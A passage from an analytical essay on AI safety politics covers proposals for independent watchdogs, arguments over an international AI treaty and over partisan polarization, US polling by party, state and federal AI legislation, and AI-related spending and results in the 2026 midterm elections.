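Raemon therefore wants different people to do the campaigning and the evaluating. The evaluators ("watchdogs") would look into candidates privately while fundraising is still quiet, then publish their assessments so that others could check them. They would give the most credit to politicians who had stood by a principle when doing so hurt them or had passed a useful bill, and the least to those who had merely said sensible things in private. They would work as individuals, because colleagues in an organization protect each other's reputations. Raemon had earlier felt uneasy about giving money to the congressional candidate Carrick Flynn mostly because Flynn was an effective altruist. Raemon was more comfortable later giving $7,000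 to Alex Bores, who had already got an AI safety bill passed.

The scheme depends on donors who will listen when a watchdog criticizes their favourite, and on informants who will keep talking after the criticism appears. Its reasoning also links the two claims, because a coalition that thinks badly can win and still fail if the trusted experts it puts in charge are wrong about which limits on AI would work. Raemon cites the environmental movement as a warning, arguing that it made things worse by opposing nuclear power.

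### Law and the votes to pass it

Yudkowsky himself now argues for a major political project, an international treaty to control AI. He published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Yudkowsky expects that superintelligence, AI far smarter than people, would kill everyone, wherever it was built. He argues that a local ban would protect nobody, because a data centre in Iceland would be as deadly as one next door. He also argues that violence against a company or its leaders would not help, since rivals would buy the chips and hire the researchers. His treaty would gather the specialized chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Governments would enforce it, as a last resort with a conventional airstrike on an illegal data centre.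 He cites the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it despite hating each other.

On this view, progress is close to all or nothing. Stopping one coal plant makes the world slightly cooler, but shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people. A commenter reasonably objected that delay could allow time for a treaty or technical work, and that local laws can encourage other places to follow.

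The essay is consistent with the 2007 post, which called politics an important subject for individual thought, and it repeats the post's complaint about how people behave around politics. Yudkowsky writes that some opponents of regulation reason that extinction cannot be a real danger, because if it were, somebody could use it to justify violence. He remarks that people always behave this way around politics. But he found politicians more sensible than he had expected. When people proposing a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that AI built abroad would be just as dangerous, and they later added limits on exporting chips.

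He says little about how such a treaty would get through a legislature. Kuperman's *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* replies that it would need an electoral movement, because Congress often ignores popular policies that do not threaten its members' seats. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, and since 1999 more have opposed the embargo on Cuba than supported it, but federal law had not changed on either issue when Kuperman wrote. Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, but the Environmental Protection Agency did not ban its chrysotile form until 2024. AI regulation also faces a rich lobby that will take part in elections whether or not supporters of regulation do.

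Kuperman wants Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of effective altruism, to run for president. A critic used made-up odds to argue that persuasion would be the better bet if it gave a 10% chance of the eventual president accepting a treaty, while a campaign gave a friendly outsider a 1% chance of winning. Kuperman replied that the two go together, because politicians will not listen until a campaign has shown that voters care. If so, the 10% depends partly on somebody running. Another commenter pointed out that many people in AI safety already support candidates. The disagreement is mostly about how much of this to do and how openly.

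Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues more directly against the warning. He agrees that greater hostility on the right would be bad, but denies that partisan support causes such hostility when an issue is popular and voters care about it. He argues that politicians can gain from adopting a popular cause without harming it. When Senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wingers responded that they disliked him but agreed. Trump retreated on tariffs and on what Lovely calls the occupation of Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. Lovely concludes that AI safety needs people with large audiences, many of whom are partisan, and that its donors should support groups on both the right and the left.

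The reaction to Sanders is a counterexample to the idea that people reject whatever the other side proposes, though enthusiastic posts on social media are weak evidence about voters. The retreats show less, because turmoil in the bond market also pressed Trump on tariffs, and a president can abandon a policy much faster than Congress can pass a law and keep it in force. Kuperman's examples suggest that popularity achieves little by itself, so Lovely's case rests mainly on how much voters care. That case also doesn't address the epistemic claim, since a movement could gain from partisan allies and still reason worse because of them.

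Other people hope to make voters care by joining forces with those who worry about jobs, children or surveillance. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026), Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls the movement's reluctance a kind of "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will deal with AI in any case, and that whichever organized groups turn up will shape the result. The commentator Anton Leicht replies that a popular movement may drop extinction risk, and could waste the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation. A 2025 survey by Seismic found that extinction came last among the public's worries about AI. Supporters of a coalition take this as proof that the cause needs allies, but it also supports Leicht's argument, because the partners who care least about extinction will be the first to give it up when they negotiate.

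One reader of *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* wanted an alliance with the left in particular, and thought that more suspicion of commercial motives would have kept safety researchers from joining the companies now racing each other. The author answered that much of the left considers AI a scam. That is a serious obstacle, although someone in the same exchange named Sanders as a prominent leftist who talks about extinction.

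### Power and whose values count

A different objection is that AI governance can't be separated from politics, because it determines who will hold power. *Extreme power concentration* explains one way AI could shift power. Rulers have always needed many people's cooperation, including that of soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall. AI systems that replaced these people might be far more loyal, and those who already own capital would control them. Rules about who may build or run such systems would therefore partly determine who governs.

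In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that rationalists had trained themselves not to see power dynamics. Early on, influential rationalists deliberately avoided the question of whose values an AI would serve, for fear of setting companies and states against each other. Critch thought this might once have been wise but had become pointless, since the competition had arrived anyway. He also suspected that Yudkowsky's 2007 post, "Politics is the Mind-Killer", had contributed to the problem. He found 32 posts that cited it and had a score of at least 32, and suggested that readers who feared going "funny in the head" over politics might avoid the subject and never learn to think about it well. At least five people he respected had told him they found it hard to think about topics on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them.

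The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that Critch was confusing two activities, studying how conflict could prevent everyone from getting what they want and trying to shift power from one group to another. Christiano estimated that 10 to 20% of the community's work dealt with situations involving several AIs or several parties, compared with less than 2% of the 2020 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He wrote that the community avoided only the fighting, and he thought that was largely the right choice. Critch answered that the community should be compared with people skilled at shifting power, and that a dislike of their methods had made it reluctant to study them. Christiano's figures are rough, but they make it hard to argue that the community ignored conflict altogether. They don't show whether it understood political power, and the surprise over foreign aid suggests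 that Critch had a point.

Some critics think the movement should also worry about its own desire for power. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo warns that attempts to control other people tend to backfire, which creates more worry and then further attempts at control. He recommends work that will be useful if the rest of the world cooperates, and expects more people to join as AI improves. A related argument within the movement is for "sociopolitical thinking", the study of the large social forces that determine what a policy does after it is adopted. Badly designed AI rules could concentrate power or obstruct safety research, even if they are well intended.

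Researchers in AI ethics have long asked whose values count in alignment, the field that tries to make AI do what people want. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, report the complaint that a group made up largely of well-educated, affluent white men claims to speak for humanity. Alignment also involves hard choices that no technical result can settle for everybody, such as whether an AI should follow individual or collective preferences, and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas themselves note that the word "alignment" hides these choices.

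Yet they also want to keep the debate from becoming polarized, and cite climate change and Covid as warnings. The two positions are consistent because people can fight over who should control AI without dividing by party. Bristow and colleagues write that when opinions sort into two camps, societies lose their "surprising validators", people whose support for a view is persuasive because nobody expected it. A conservative who calls for limits on AI companies can be a surprising validator only while other conservatives still regard the question as open.

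## What polls, laws and elections show about AI and the US parties

If the strategic claim is right, Republican support for AI safety should fall as Democrats take up the issue. By September 2026, many Democratic politicians had taken it up and President Trump was attacking it, but most Republican voters still wanted the government to regulate AI.

### Voters

Pew Research Center has asked Americans some of the same questions about AI for several years. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports its figures on general worry, and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports those on confidence. Both count independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

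| Pew question | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| | 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% |

Republicans were at first more worried about AI than Democrats. Democrats caught up by 2025, partly because their concern rose from 31% in 2021 and partly because Republican concern fell. The figures on government changed direction after a Republican replaced a Democrat in the White House, so they probably measure trust in the president as much as opinions about AI. The figures on companies are better evidence that the parties are diverging, since the gap grew from one point in 2024 to 12 points in 2026.

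In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). An Annenberg survey from early 2026 found a gap of similar size, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying the government had done too little about AI, as ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports. Majorities of both parties therefore held these views.

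The gap shrinks when pollsters ask about particular safety rules. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports a survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch, and 72% of each wanted mandatory tests before release. The institute campaigns for regulation, and people are likely to favour an off switch if they haven't heard its drawbacks. But Baeza Garcia's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (2026) also reports strong support in both parties, in this case for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a question that did include a drawback: 86% favoured independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Even if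 everyone opposed was a Republican, they would be a minority of the party.

Republicans and Democrats disagree more about international cooperation on AI. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

A Politico poll in September 2026 found much the same pattern. In it, 63% of respondents thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, note that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters called this "almost certain". But according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump voters were especially keen to keep a lead over countries such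 as China. Another poll that Hashim and colleagues cite found 60% in favour of slowing down even if China got ahead, so the wording of the question evidently matters a lot. The parties seem to agree about the danger but disagree about how much to give up to avoid it.

Trump's position on AI has had little effect on his supporters' views. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken in mid-September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job but only 40% approved of his AI policy. In the same poll, 73% of Republicans chose safety as their priority and 18% chose innovation. In May, Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) had found that only 13% of Trump's voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

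Republican voters have followed their party on AI less closely than Cohen's welfare experiments might suggest. His students read about parties that were nearly unanimous, whereas Republicans in 2026 could see Trump dismissing the danger and Senator Josh Hawley investigating it. Many may not have heard Trump's view at all, since 42% had no opinion of his AI policy. If Republican politicians unite on the issue, their voters could still follow them.

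Voters also had no clear preference for either party on AI before the election. In a March poll by NBC News, which The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted, 20% of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% chose Democrats. In AP-NORC's September poll, 21% chose Republicans, 23% chose Democrats and 39% trusted neither. Democrats led by 51% to 46% in an April poll by Fox News (2026), but that was within the margin of error.

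### Politicians

The best evidence for the strategic claim is the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. The order, which Biden signed in October 2023, required companies training the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, among other things. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

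The accusation was easier to make because Biden's order included more than safety tests. In it, he also told agencies to fight discrimination by algorithms and to look after workers. This fits the advice to keep AI safety separate from causes associated with the left, though nobody knows whether a narrower order would have survived.

It might not have, because some of Trump's backers wanted it gone for their own reasons. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, endorsed him in July 2024 and complained about Democratic technology policy. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, became his adviser on AI. Investors like these would presumably have opposed the order no matter who had signed it.

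Industry interests also divided the Democrats. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Newsom and Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, are both Democrats, so hostility to the other party can't explain the veto.

The fight over state laws is even harder to explain by party loyalty. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, pushed a Senate version that used federal broadband money as leverage. Republican governors objected, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, also a Republican, moved to strike the ban. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That count overstates the agreement, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. But if opposing AI regulation were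 part of the party's identity, Republicans would have fought harder to keep the ban.

After Congress again declined to block state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds. The order could not cancel any state law by itself, and Republicans remained divided. *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida as still among the loudest advocates of state regulation in October 2026.

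In September 2026 the leaders of several top AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, called for slower development. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces", while Sacks replied that companies worried about their speed could slow down without a law. Sacks and other Trump allies suspected the biggest companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. Trump was rejecting a request from the richest part of the industry, so "industry interests" is too broad an explanation for his position. It was closer to that of investors who wanted fewer rules, and to his own view that the country that wins at AI wins everything.

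Basu thought a consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029. Yet on 29 September, about two weeks after calling the opposition to AI a "SICK conspiracy", Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. The accord is voluntary, like the commitments Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023, and is far weaker than a law. But it suggests that Trump's opposition to regulation was less fixed than it sounded.

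Other Republicans had already moved toward regulating AI. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that development had to slow down. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Senator John Thune was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, and that in October the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee supported a "kill switch". Biden's order probably became a target partly because he had acted first, but that explains much less of what Republicans did afterwards, when they disagreed mainly with each other.

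### From Carrick Flynn to Alex Bores

Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance, ran for a new congressional seat in Oregon in 2022. He campaigned mostly on preventing pandemics. A super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, spent more than $10 million supporting him. Its money came mainly from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Many local Democrats resented this, and Flynn lost the primary to Andrea Salinas, with about 18% of the vote to her 37%.

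Alex Bores started from a much stronger position in 2026. He was a sitting member of the New York State Assembly and had sponsored an AI safety law. He also had active opponents in the AI industry. AI super PACs spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That was more than two fifths of the $50.7 million that the two main networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. He said afterwards that the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He may be right, though a defeated candidate has good reason to say so.

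The two campaigns suggest that money has a limited effect and that by 2026 AI was important enough to fight over. They provide almost no evidence about the strategic claim, because Republicans don't vote in Democratic primaries in either state. The general election is more useful for judging that claim.

### The midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. Three groups of AI donors with different ideas about parties had taken part in the election.

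Leading the Future, the main network opposed to strict regulation, backed candidates of both parties. It had started with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By October it was in trouble, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

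Public First, which supports safety rules and received $40 million from Anthropic through a linked nonprofit, also deliberately backed both parties. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates with ties to the industry. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) says they wanted to make AI money toxic and to make the Democrats the party that stands up to it. This is what people who warn against politicization fear. Gage runs an advocacy group, the Higher Ground Institute, but takes her spending totals from a tracker kept by the news site Transformer. It lists $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups in favour of regulation.

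The industry's political spending did badly in competitive races. Leading the Future's largest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina and lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Accounts differ on whether that was the group's only competitive race or one of three, but the group lost all of them. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted cryptocurrency and AI groups together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

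The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener, who took a House seat in San Francisco. Most of its Republicans lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. All ten candidates the two smaller groups attacked also lost. These results don't establish that siding with Democrats works and courting Republicans doesn't, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and nine of the ten targets were Republicans. Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

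The swing also matters for the strategic claim because a movement can't control which of the candidates it supports will win. Public First looked for champions in both parties, as the warnings recommend, and still ended up with mostly Democratic ones.

### How much AI mattered to voters

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took exit polling as proof that AI and data centers were one of the year's biggest issues. Hashim disagreed in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judging that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

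Hashim has better evidence. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites two polls. When a New York Times/Siena poll asked people to name the most important issue for their vote in their own words, fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI or data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. The exit poll asked about AI by name and let people call any number of issues a major factor. It also combined AI with data centers, which many voters dislike because of the effect on their electricity bills. Voters can also take the danger seriously without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don’t care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

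An issue can still matter in elections when few voters care intensely about it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford point out that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, yet people who vote on them alone can decide close elections. Campaigns evidently thought AI was worth spending money on. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning about extinction.

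Republicans competed for the same voters. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centers, although Trump was urging companies to build more. This is some evidence for Garrison Lovely's argument that politicians gain from adopting a popular cause, whichever side took it up first.

The local votes on data centers are the clearest case of agreement across party lines. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 measures in ten states. The side wanting restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes overall. In Wilmington, Ohio, the seat of a heavily Republican county, about 80% voted to overturn the council's rezoning of farmland. In Alhambra, a Democratic city near Los Angeles, 83% voted to secure a ban. Earlier in the year, 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their area, according to the Annenberg Public Policy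 Center's *AI Topline* (2026). That party gap seems to have mattered little once a town had a real proposal to consider.

Lundry calls 2026 an affordability election in which data centers were the part of the cost of living that voters could see. If so, these votes are weak evidence of what voters think about AI safety. A town that rejects a data center over power bills may be content to see it built elsewhere, where the company can train the same model.

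This evidence doesn't settle whether the movement was right to enter politics. We can't know what would have happened in 2026 if safety groups had stayed out, and there were other large changes that year. AI became far more capable, company leaders began warning about their own products, voters heard much more about the subject, and control of Congress changed hands. Trump may have signed the accord because of partisan pressure, as Lovely would expect, or because the companies had asked for restraint. People who warn against politicization can also fairly say that it is still early, since Republicans and Democrats responded to climate change in similar ways at first too.

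### Plans for 2028

Democrats are now trying to make the issue theirs. Mills and Curi report that mentions of technology on X by 21 possible presidential candidates nearly quadrupled between January and October 2026, according to an analysis commissioned by Reset Tech, a group that campaigns for regulation. Much of this was about data centers and phones in schools, so it isn't a platform on extinction. After the election, the advocacy group Climate Power published an exit poll that put Democrats 21 points ahead on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power had an interest in the result, but a lead that size would be a big change from the near tie on AI in general in earlier polls.

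The Democrats have not agreed on what to do with their advantage. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Others prefer a select committee or federal safety reviews. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect these differences to grow because voters in 2028 will judge the party on what it has achieved.

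Hashim thinks a law requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models could pass in the first months of 2027. The morning after the election, he wrote that the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats. That would leave them four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump would still have to sign the bill unless two thirds of each house overrode his veto.
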